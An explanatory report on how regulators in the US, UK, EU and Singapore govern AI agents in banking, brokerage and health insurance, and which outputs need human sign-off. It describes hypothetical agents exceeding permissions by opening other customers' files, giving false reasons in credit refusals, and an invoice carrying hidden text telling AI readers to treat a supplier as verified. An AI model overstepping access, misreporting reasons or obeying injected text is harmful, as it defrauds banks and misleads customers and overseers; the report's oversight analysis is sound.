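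The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance in a footnote, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud. For anything the guidance doesn't cover, the agencies refer banks to the banks' own risk management and governance.

For the importer's application, the guidance covers the statistical model that produces the risk rating but not a fixed rule, such as "any company registered in this country gets the highest rating", because the agencies exclude deterministic rules from their definition of a model. It also doesn't cover the agent that traces the owners, passes them to the rating model and drafts a recommendation. If the agent misses an owner, the rating will be wrong even though the rating model has passed every test. A bank that validates only what the guidance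 covers would not find that fault.

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including agents. There was no sign of it by early December 2026.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that responsibility for agents falls to every existing part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit. It suggests testing whether the bank can name, without first making a phone call, the individual accountable for each agent now running in its critical processes. Several departments might each show that they had looked at one part of the onboarding agent without any of them having approved the whole.

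The guidance is still missing, but examiners are already asking about AI. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), relaying a June Reuters report, describes regulators doing so in routine bank examinations. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) reports that state attorneys general asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which spent the year keeping agents outside their guidance.

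### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is misleading because the OCC, following a recent executive order, uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law calls artificial intelligence, along with their promise and growing capabilities. The term would therefore cover even a chatbot that tells customers when a branch opens.

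The OCC wrote the framework for its examiners with the help of AI, and a human reviewer edited and approved the text. It creates no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework does give banks an idea of what examiners may consider, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

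The main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may rate a use of AI by those consequences, by the amount of human oversight and by the "transfer of agency", roughly how far the bank lets the system act for it. Technical sophistication matters less; in the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Likewise, the same language model could pose low risk when drafting a summary of the importer's owners but much higher risk when opening the importer's account.

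The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. Two components appear under two pillars each. The last column below applies each pillar to an invented agent that checks new business customers.

| Pillar | Components | For the onboarding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | It may search the registry and draft a rating, but may not open an account |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | The bank works out what would happen if the agent missed a sanctioned owner |
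| Control | Cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls | An analyst approves each rating, and the agent cannot open other customers' files |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | A named manager sees how many ratings analysts corrected each month |
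| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | Staff can switch the agent off and return to manual checks |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | An auditor can find out from the records why the agent cleared a name |

Under the purpose pillar, a bank may write down what the agent is and is not for, which data and systems it may use, and which actions it may take. It may also state when a person has to review the agent's work or suspend the agent, and who or what may start it. Another agent could start it, perhaps one that nobody had in mind when the bank approved the first. Morrison Foerster notes that a bank may write this down before deployment and again after a material change.

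The factors for rating risk include the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the sensitivity of the data, the agent's permissions and its links to other systems. Reversibility is especially important in onboarding because the bank can close an account it should not have opened but may not be able to recover money that has already left.

Under the framework, whether a person approves each output (human-in-the-loop) or monitors the agent as it runs (human-on-the-loop) may depend on consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume. These factors can conflict. An analyst can study twenty ratings a day but not two thousand, so high volume favours monitoring, while the risk of accepting a company with a sanctioned owner favours approving each case. Neither option ensures that reviewers catch the mistakes.

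Some of the other components extend familiar controls to the ways an agent can fail. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that cause serious harm. Security staff may treat each tool the agent can use as a possible way in for an attacker. Plans for failure may cover outside agents that deal with the bank, such as one the importer uses to fill in its application.

Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If the onboarding agent overlooks a sanctioned owner, for example, the bank has the same compliance problem and legal duties as it would if an analyst had made the mistake.

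Almost everything in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do. This makes it adaptable, and the OCC intends to update it regularly. It also allows two banks to rate the same agent differently while both remain consistent with the framework. The OCC's illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers is an aid to examiners' judgement and is no more binding than the rest.

### Why an agent is harder to validate

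Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post for banks that run agents, traces the main difficulty to the definition of a model. The agencies define a model as a complex method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", whereas an agent produces actions. Validators have good methods for checking whether an estimate is accurate, but less experience checking whether an action is authorised, reversible and within limits. A blog post carries little authority, but the problem does follow from the definition.

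Validators can test the statistical rating model by running it on 5,000 past customers and comparing the ratings with what the bank later learned about them. The old files contain all the information the model needs, and running it twice on the same file gives the same rating.

The onboarding agent chooses what to look at, so old files may not be enough to test it. If it asks the importer for a shareholder agreement that no analyst requested, the file contains no answer and the test cannot continue. The validators then have to invent a reply, build a simulated customer and registry, or try the agent on live applications under close supervision. A simulation is safer, but its applications may be tidier than real ones. A supervised trial is realistic but slow, and it may not include unusual cases.

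The agent may also take different steps when it processes the same file again, so validators can't rely on one successful run. Even when the rating is correct, the agent may have acted improperly, for example by opening another customer's confidential file to find the importer's owner. That case would count as a success in outcomes analysis, so validators also have to examine the agent's steps.

Rare actions are the hardest to test for. If an agent does something it is not allowed to do in 1 of every 500 cases, independently of the other cases, a test on 100 files has about an 82% chance of missing it (0.998 to the power of 100). The bank would need about 1,500 files for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures hold only if the test files resemble the applications the agent will receive, which is doubtful if some applicants are trying to deceive it.

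Conceptual soundness is also hard to assess in an agent. A validator can read the formula behind a conventional rating model and ask why it gives so much weight to the customer's country, but a language model has no comparable formula. When a conventional model's theory is hard to evaluate, the Federal Reserve suggests comparing the model with others or measuring how interpretable it is. A bank could apply the first method by giving the same files to its agent, a different agent and an experienced analyst, and examining the cases where they disagree. The analyst is the more useful comparison, because two agents built on similar language models may make the same mistake.

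No test can establish that an agent will always keep within its limits, so the bank should enforce as many of those limits as it can in software. An agent without access to the payments system cannot make a payment, whatever its language model produces. For actions the agent does need to take, a check can run just before each one. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a proposal for such checks with financial and technology firms, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. Its checkpoints verify and record each proposed action before the agent carries it out, to keep it within a set mandate and risk limits, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* adds that the framework also defines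 how human oversight is activated.

Firms have tried the framework in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews. A checkpoint can confirm that the onboarding agent is allowed to submit a rating, but not that the rating is right. The bank still needs validation for that, along with a person's sign-off wherever the law or its own policy requires one.

Much of the older procedure applies easily to an agent. The bank can list it in the inventory, name an owner, document its purpose and monitor it. Effective challenge may matter even more than before, because the agent's builders have probably watched it succeed many times and find it hard to imagine how it might fail.

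### When the vendor updates the model

Few banks will build their own language model, so most will depend on a vendor that releases new versions. The bank approves a combination of the language model, its own instructions, the tools and the data. If the vendor then replaces the language model, the instructions will be unchanged, but the test results will be from an agent the bank no longer uses.

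The April guidance addresses a similar problem with conventional products. Even when a vendor refuses to reveal its code, data or methods, the agencies consider it sound practice to validate the product, understand its design and keep checking its performance. The OCC's November framework is closer to the case of an agent. Morrison Foerster reports that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models. The bank may also review privacy again when the model or provider changes.

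The framework refers to "material" changes, but nobody can be sure whether a new language model is a material change until someone has tested it. Suppose the bank keeps 200 test files and runs both versions on them. The old version gets 10 wrong and the new one gets 8, but 6 of those 8 are files that the old version handled correctly, and all 6 involve companies owned through trusts. The lower total doesn't show this new weakness, and analysts used to the old version's errors may not look for it.

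The bank could still approve the new version on the condition that an analyst handles every company owned through a trust. To do so, it needs time to test the version before the change takes effect, and whether it gets that time depends mainly on its contract with the vendor. The bank can ask for a fixed version, advance notice of changes and a period in which both versions are available. A fixed version only postpones the problem, because vendors eventually retire old models.

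The vendor is not the only source of change. A bank might set out in advance how much work each kind of change requires, for example like this:

| Change | What the bank does before approving it |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a new language model | Runs all the test files on both versions and reads every file where the results differ |
| The bank rewords an instruction | Runs the test files that the instruction affects, and a sample of the others |
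| The agent gains a tool that can change records | Rates its risk again, reviews its permissions and tests how it uses the tool |
| The bank extends the agent to charities | Collects new test files and approves the new use separately |

The third change deserves the most caution, even though the language model stays the same, because the bank has given the agent more authority. The agent could previously only recommend a rating, but it can now enter one in the customer's record. A bank that reviews its agents only when the vendor announces a new version would miss this change.

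### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK has kept agents within its ordinary approach to model risk. The main document is Supervisory Statement 1/23 (SS1/23) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The statement's five principles cover identifying and rating models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk. According to the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), the statement applies only to firms that have permission to use internal models to calculate how much capital they must hold. These tend to be large banks, so many smaller UK banks fall outside it, much as many smaller US banks fall outside the main focus of SR 26-2.

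SS1/23 has been in force since May 2024. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes it as a "live supervisory expectation with enforcement bite", in sharp contrast to the US promise of no criticism. Lagan explains in *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* that an amendment of April 2026 tightened the statement by extending it to stress-testing models. Those models estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis, so the amendment does little to clarify how to approve an onboarding agent.

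The PRA has instead discussed with banks how the existing principles apply to AI. It held two sessions with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). Breeden and Woods, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to the Chancellor in April 2026 that most participants in separate AI roundtables did not yet see a need for detailed AI-specific rules. Their views should carry somewhat less weight because firms seldom ask for more rules. The Bank's plans for 2026 included an AI Consortium report that would cover agents, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*.

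Singapore has gone furthest towards general expectations for AI. On 7 October 2026 MAS issued guidelines that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, with no minimum size and no exclusion for agents. The main expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that firms have clear accountability for AI risks and manage those risks throughout a system's life and in third-party products, all in proportion to the risk. A draft from November 2025 rated each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it, according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore* (2026). Reliance resembles the OCC's transfer of agency, but the draft also counted complexity, which the OCC weighs less heavily.

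Under guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), financial firms are accountable for the AI in the services they deliver even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a vendor's agent gets worse after an update, a Singapore bank using it therefore remains responsible, though it may have a claim against the vendor under the contract.

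Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that firms should meet the first part of the guidelines from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. MAS will also ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful, so the details may change before the second date.

If a bank uses the same onboarding agent in New York and Singapore, Singapore's AI guidelines cover the agent but the American model risk guidance excludes it. Keeping two approval files for the same software would make mistakes more likely, especially after an update. The bank would do better to prepare one file that meets the Singapore guidelines and show it to the American examiners when they ask.

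## Bank decisions and records that a person must approve

After a bank approves its onboarding agent for use, it still has to decide which of the agent's outputs need a person's sign-off every time. Under US rules, some documents need approval from a person with a particular qualification, while for others the bank is responsible and can choose who decides.

### Suspicious activity reports

Suppose three months after opening its account, the importer receives eleven large transfers from a company with no obvious link to its trade and sends most of the money abroad the next day. Monitoring software raises an alert. An agent collects the account history, compares it with the payments the importer said it expected, and looks up the sender. If the transfers look suspicious enough, the bank has to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN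 is the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

Under *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 days if it has not identified a suspect. The eCFR's *§ 1023.320 Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions* puts a similar duty on brokerages. The duty falls on the firm, and the bank rule does not require a human to decide whether to file.

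Other texts do give people a role. Banks must designate one or more individuals to coordinate and monitor daily compliance, as FinCEN (2026) explains in a proposed rule. The FFIEC's manual for bank examiners, *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, calls for written procedures that identify the people or departments responsible for deciding whether to file. The manual is guidance, and a department could in principle use an agent. But according to the ABA Banking Journal (2021), when a business unit and the Bank Secrecy Act officer disagree about a customer, the officer decides, because the officer must be free of influence from the people who earn money from that customer.

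An agent could reintroduce that influence. If the business unit writes the agent's instructions and wants fewer alerts, the agent may close cases that the officer would have reported, and the officer will never see them. The FFIEC manual addresses a similar risk in older monitoring software by stating that changes should generally need approval from the officer or senior management. A bank could sensibly apply the same control to the agent's instructions.

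FinCEN's position on automation is encouraging, but it comes mostly from a proposal. Under the April 2026 plan described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), before taking action against a bank, the bureau's director would consider whether the bank uses tools, such as AI, that show its compliance programme is effective. A bank that bought an agent would therefore still need to show results. The bank would also still need a designated compliance officer, who must be in the United States. The plan would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final rule, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. It was still a proposal in late October, as Haque (2026) reports in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*.

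Banks already have some freedom in what they do after filing a suspicious activity report. In answers to common questions published in October 2025, the agencies said that a bank need not conduct a separate review, "manual or otherwise", to check whether the suspicious activity has continued. It may rely on reasonably designed procedures instead, according to the NCUA (2025), the credit union regulator. A bank also does not have to document a decision not to file. According to the Federal Reserve's copy, the answers do not change any legal requirement.

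An agent can therefore do nearly everything up to the decision, including drafting the full report. Most banks will probably want the officer or a named deputy to make the decision. Closing an alert also needs attention, because it is a decision not to file. If the agent may close alerts on its own, the bank should record the reasons for closing them, even though it has no duty to, so that someone can check a sample later.

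Under long-standing guidance, an automated alert doesn't by itself start the 30-day deadline, because someone first has to look into it. But an agent may look into the alert overnight and conclude that the transfers are suspicious. A cautious bank would count the 30 days from that conclusion, even if no employee reads it for a week.

The bank also has to keep the report secret, including the fact that it exists. If the agent saves its draft in the importer's general customer file, a customer service chatbot with access to the file could tell the importer about it.

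### Brokerage messages that a principal must approve

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body whose rules bind its member brokerages in the US, has a much stricter rule for messages to customers. Under Rule 2210, a registered principal (a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA registration) must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) defines a retail communication as a written communication to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm may supervise in other ways.

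If an agent sends the same note recommending a bond fund to 25 customers on Monday and to one more on Friday, the note becomes a retail communication that should have been approved before Monday. The firm therefore has to limit the number of recipients in the software or get the note approved before the agent first sends it.

The principal who approves a retail communication must hold a registration that covers the product it describes. A Series 26 registration covers investment companies and variable contracts. According to FINRA's answers to questions about the rule, it does not qualify its holder to approve a retail communication about a business development company, a type of fund that lends to businesses. An agent that sends drafts for approval therefore needs a record of each principal's registrations. The agent can write the draft, look for exaggerated claims and attach the evidence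 for each figure, but it cannot approve the draft.

Exceptions include posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services. A chatbot's answers can fall into any of FINRA's categories, depending on what they contain and who receives them. The firm is responsible for all its communications, whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

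In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement to approve every retail communication in advance, partly because AI can produce so many so quickly. Firms would set their own written procedures for deciding which ones a principal must see first, based on factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message contains a recommendation, and the preparer's experience. They would also have to train staff and check that people follow the procedures. Comments closed on 11 September 2026, and the existing requirement stands until a change takes effect.

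FINRA's figures suggest that a principal's approval is a weak guarantee that a retail communication is compliant. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Of 4,501 filed before first use, 24% were noncompliant. A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it, so a person had presumably approved the noncompliant ones too. The filings are not a random sample of what firms send, and the second group includes many from new firms, whose first-year filings were noncompliant 69% of the time.

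Gupta, in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, calls it "theater" to review any one message when a model has drafted ten thousand. Gupta, who works in model risk but wrote in a personal capacity, wants firms to show that they control the system that produces the messages. The argument is persuasive for ten thousand variations on an account reminder but weaker for a single recommendation of a complicated fund, which a competent principal can read in ten minutes. FINRA's proposal would let firms treat the two kinds of message differently.

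FINRA's statements on agents in general have much less force than Rule 2210. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" among the risks and suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert describes the agents firms are exploring, including some that execute trades, and says that the post creates no new requirements. FINRA published the post on 27 January 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026).

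FINRA's 2027 oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. It suggests narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. A firm that lets an agent make payments would not break a rule just by ignoring this advice, but it would have to show that its supervision is reasonably designed, as FINRA's Rule 3110 requires.

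### Payments and account changes

Banks use maker-checker for many of the actions on FINRA's list. American Banker's examples of work that needs two people include high-value payments, sanctions screening and settlement instructions, which tell a bank where to send money or securities. The two-person requirement is usually company policy.

A contract can make a two-approval rule harder to change. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted as law, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent order. If the importer's contract requires two approvals and the bank accepts a fraudulent order with only one, the bank may have to refund the money. Before an agent replaces either approver,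 someone should read the customer contracts as well as the SOP.

Agents can also let one person act as both maker and checker. An employee might ask an agent to pay a supplier, look over the form the agent has filled in, and click "approve". The bank's log would show one user preparing the payment and another approving it, even though only one person took part. For maker-checker to work, the bank has to treat whoever instructs the agent as the maker and have somebody else approve the payment. Anyone who can edit the agent's standing instructions should not be the checker either.

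Changes to account details need as much care as payments. If a fraudster persuades the bank to replace a supplier's account number, the next genuine payment will go to the wrong account. An agent can read the request, compare it with past correspondence and prepare the change. A person can then call the supplier on the phone number already on file, and a different person can release the change.

### Credit refusals

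If the importer applies for a credit line and the bank refuses, US law regulates how the bank explains the refusal more closely than who or what makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to notify applicants and, in many cases, to give specific reasons. Consumers usually get notice within 30 days of a completed application. Similar rules protect businesses with revenue of up to $1 million, while larger ones get written reasons if they ask in time. The lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

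None of this requires that a person make the decision to refuse a loan. If a person signs off on refusals, it is normally because the bank's credit policy requires it. But the rules do require a bank's board to approve loans to the bank's own directors and executives in advance if the loans exceed certain amounts.

PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* describes how an agent could collect a loan applicant's missing documents, check the information for inconsistencies and prepare the file for final review. An agent could also write the refusal notice, which must give the reasons the lender actually used, but the agent might give the wrong ones. Suppose a scoring model marks an importer down for its short trading history and existing debts. The agent, which has processed hundreds of old refusal letters, writes that the importer offered insufficient collateral. A reviewer who reads only the letter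 can't tell that this specific, plausible reason is false.

The safest arrangement is to take the reasons from the scoring model or the written lending criteria and use the agent only to put them into plain English. If a language model makes the decision, it is much harder to give accurate reasons, because its stated reasons may not match what produced the answer. The bank could test them by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the decision changes. For example, if the importer would still be refused with twice the collateral, the refusal was probably not about collateral.

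### Financial reports and their certification

Agents have begun to help with accounting, for example at Goldman Sachs, but people must still certify the financial reports. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US-listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material misstatement, and that they are responsible for the company's controls over disclosure and financial reporting. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

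Banks, listed or not, also file a quarterly Call Report on their finances with their regulators. The chief financial officer signs it, and two or three directors, depending on the type of bank, attest that it is correct. A bank can't delegate these signatures to an AI agent.

Below that level, the law is much more flexible. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions have management's "general or specific authorization". A general authorisation can cover a class of routine entries, so the statute doesn't require a person to approve each one. An agent could match thousands of trades against payments and post the small corrections that a written policy allows.

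But the executives need some basis for their certification, and the auditors need evidence that the controls worked. If a manager reviews the agent's reconciliations by clicking "reviewed" at the end of each month, an auditor will want to know what the manager looked at and how large a discrepancy the manager would have questioned. The bank therefore has to keep the agent's inputs, the instructions it had at the time and a record of what the reviewer corrected.

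### When a credit score counts as a decision in the European Union

European law comes closer than US law to giving a borrower the right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal of credit is the standard example. Only individuals have this right, so the importing company cannot invoke it, though its owner could when applying for a personal loan.

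Article 22 allows a lender to automate the whole decision if it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can still ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore does not require a person to approve every loan, but a lender that fully automates its decisions needs one of these grounds and staff who can reconsider them.

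Lenders used to be able to avoid this by buying a score from a credit bureau and having an employee make the formal decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice largely ended that option in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau would not be making a decision and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

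The ruling concerned a score from another company, but it can also be unclear who really decides inside a bank. A loan officer might accept 990 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations to refuse a loan. That rate alone doesn't prove that the officer is deferring to the agent, since the recommendations may be right. But if the officer also spends twenty seconds on each file and cannot see the evidence, it would be hard to argue that a person made the decision. Guidance from European data protection authorities requires meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

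The court added to the duty to explain in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used their data, and that a mathematical formula was not enough. Since 20 November 2026, national laws under the revised Consumer Credit Directive have also had to let consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing to assess whether they can repay.

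In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that lenders could more easily treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract. This would give lenders a clearer legal ground for automated decisions, but applicants could still ask for a person to review them.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it), disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires lenders to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

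These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Even then, Article 14 will not require a person to approve each loan. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. A lender could let its agent approve routine loans while trained staff monitor the results, as long as it also complied with the GDPR. The amendments did not postpone Article 22 of the GDPR, so lenders that wait until late 2027 to arrange any human review may already be breaking the law.

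### Automated decisions and senior managers in the United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, in force since February 2026, firms may automate significant decisions in most cases without having to fit one of the three exceptions. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

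In the UK, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, so a loan officer's quick click may not be enough either. A UK lender whose officer merely clicks "approve" would usually need only to provide the safeguards, whereas an EU lender in the same position may have no legal ground for its decisions.

British regulators also hold individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can act against the manager personally if they can show the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They can also punish individuals who break the conduct rules. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system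 in 2018. It found he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed its outsourcing properly.

Under this regime, managers are judged on whether they asked how an agent was tested, who could stop it and what happened to the cases it got wrong. They do not have to approve each output. If the agent comes from a vendor, the Abarca case suggests that the vendor's assurances are not enough to answer these questions.

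### Whether an agent can be the second checker

An agent cannot replace a registered principal or a director who attests to a Call Report. But for most payments, company policy requires the second approver, and a bank could legally give that job to an agent unless a contract prevents it.

There is a good case for letting an agent approve payments. It can compare every payment with the invoice and the supplier's record, and it won't approve a friend's payment as a favour. Several human checkers can also make the same mistake. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment under a six-eyes procedure. All three believed that filling in one field on the screen would keep the principal from going out, but they needed to fill in three. A program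 that compared the outgoing total with the interest due would have caught the mistake.

Two agents may make the same mistakes, particularly if they use the same language model. Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 payments and makes 100 mistakes. A second agent that catches 90% of mistakes would miss 10 if its errors were independent of the first agent's. Now suppose that 60 of the mistakes come from a type of scanned invoice that both agents misread. The second agent misses all 60, plus 4 of the other 40, so 64 wrong payments go out. A bank that tested the second agent by planting random errors would still measure a catch rate of 90%.

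Running two agents on models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The figure comes from exam-style questions and can't be applied directly to payments, but it is a reason to doubt that two agents are independent.

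An attacker could also exploit the similarity. If a fraudulent invoice contains hidden text telling any AI reader to treat the supplier as verified, it may deceive both agents. A conventional program that compares the account number with the approved supplier list can't be deceived this way, because it never interprets the text.

American Banker describes a more cautious use, in which agents give workers feedback on completed tasks. On trading floors, agents check the client details that traders have entered and flag possible mistakes. This adds a check without removing any, so a mistake that only the agent makes does little harm. A bank that wants to go further could stop having a person check small, reversible payments to known suppliers and use a conventional program for the exact comparisons. It would still have a person check large payments, new suppliers and changes to account details.

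### Who approves each output

The table assumes that the bank has already approved the agent itself for the work, as its model risk procedures or general governance require.

| Output | Who approves it | Legal force | What an agent may do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity report | Usually the Bank Secrecy Act officer or a named deputy | Binding duty on the bank to file and to designate a compliance officer; guidance on assigning the decision | Investigate the alert, recommend a decision and draft the report |
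| Brokerage retail communication | An appropriately qualified registered principal, with some exceptions | Binding FINRA rule, which FINRA has proposed to relax | Draft the message, check its claims and send it to the right principal |
| Payment or change of account details | A person other than the one who prepared it or instructed the agent | Mostly company policy, sometimes a customer contract | Compare records, prepare the entry and flag discrepancies |
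| US credit refusal | Whoever the bank's credit policy names | Statute and binding rule on notice and reasons, with no human decider required | Prepare the file, apply the lending criteria and draft a notice with the actual reasons |
| Listed company's annual or quarterly report | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Statute | Reconcile accounts, propose entries and draft text |
| Bank Call Report | Chief financial officer, with two or three directors attesting | Statute and binding reporting requirements | Assemble the figures and explain changes since the last quarter |
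| EU consumer credit decision | A person with real authority, unless the lender has a legal ground for full automation; a person on request in most automated cases | GDPR now; AI Act oversight duties from 2 December 2027 | Score the applicant and prepare the evidence, or decide if a legal ground applies |
| UK consumer credit decision | A person if the applicant asks for one | Statute, with senior managers accountable for their areas | Decide in most cases, with the required safeguards |

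## Health care decisions that a clinician must make or sign

A growing number of US states require a qualified clinician to make or approve a health insurer's decision to deny a treatment, such as a knee operation, as medically unnecessary. An agent can often approve the request by itself. US law doesn't require a bank to involve a person when it refuses a loan. In hospitals, clinicians have long had to sign orders, prescriptions and notes, under rules that mostly don't mention AI.

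### What an insurer's agent may decide

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states and found that 84% used AI or machine learning for tasks such as prior authorisation and disease management, according to KFF.

The state laws mainly cover decisions about medical necessity, or whether a particular patient needs a particular treatment. In many states, the agent can approve the knee patient's operation if the records show the required six weeks of physiotherapy and a recent scan. If they show only two weeks of physiotherapy, the agent can mark the relevant pages and pass the case to a clinician, who decides.

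California passed an early version of this rule in 2024. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care based even partly on medical necessity. An agent that authorises six physiotherapy sessions when the surgeon asked for twelve after the operation has modified the request. If it keeps sending the request back for more records, it may have delayed it. The law lets an insurer ask for records it reasonably needs, but a cautious insurer would have a person check any request that postpones the decision.

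Colorado and Washington chose looser wording. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1139* forbids insurers to issue a medical-necessity denial based solely on an AI system's output, without a professional's review and approval. Washington's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) bars AI as the "sole means" of denying, delaying or modifying care. Clinicians in either state can probably start from an agent's draft denial, as long as they actually review the case. Using the same draft is riskier in California, where software is not allowed to take over the clinician's decision.

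| | California SB 1120 | Colorado HB26-1139 | Washington SB 5395 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 11 June 2026 |
| May AI approve a request? | Probably, though the wording is unclear | It may assist, including with faster approvals | Yes |
| Who decides a medical-necessity denial | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | A licensed clinician, physician or other regulated professional competent in the clinical issues | A licensed physician or health professional working within their scope of practice |
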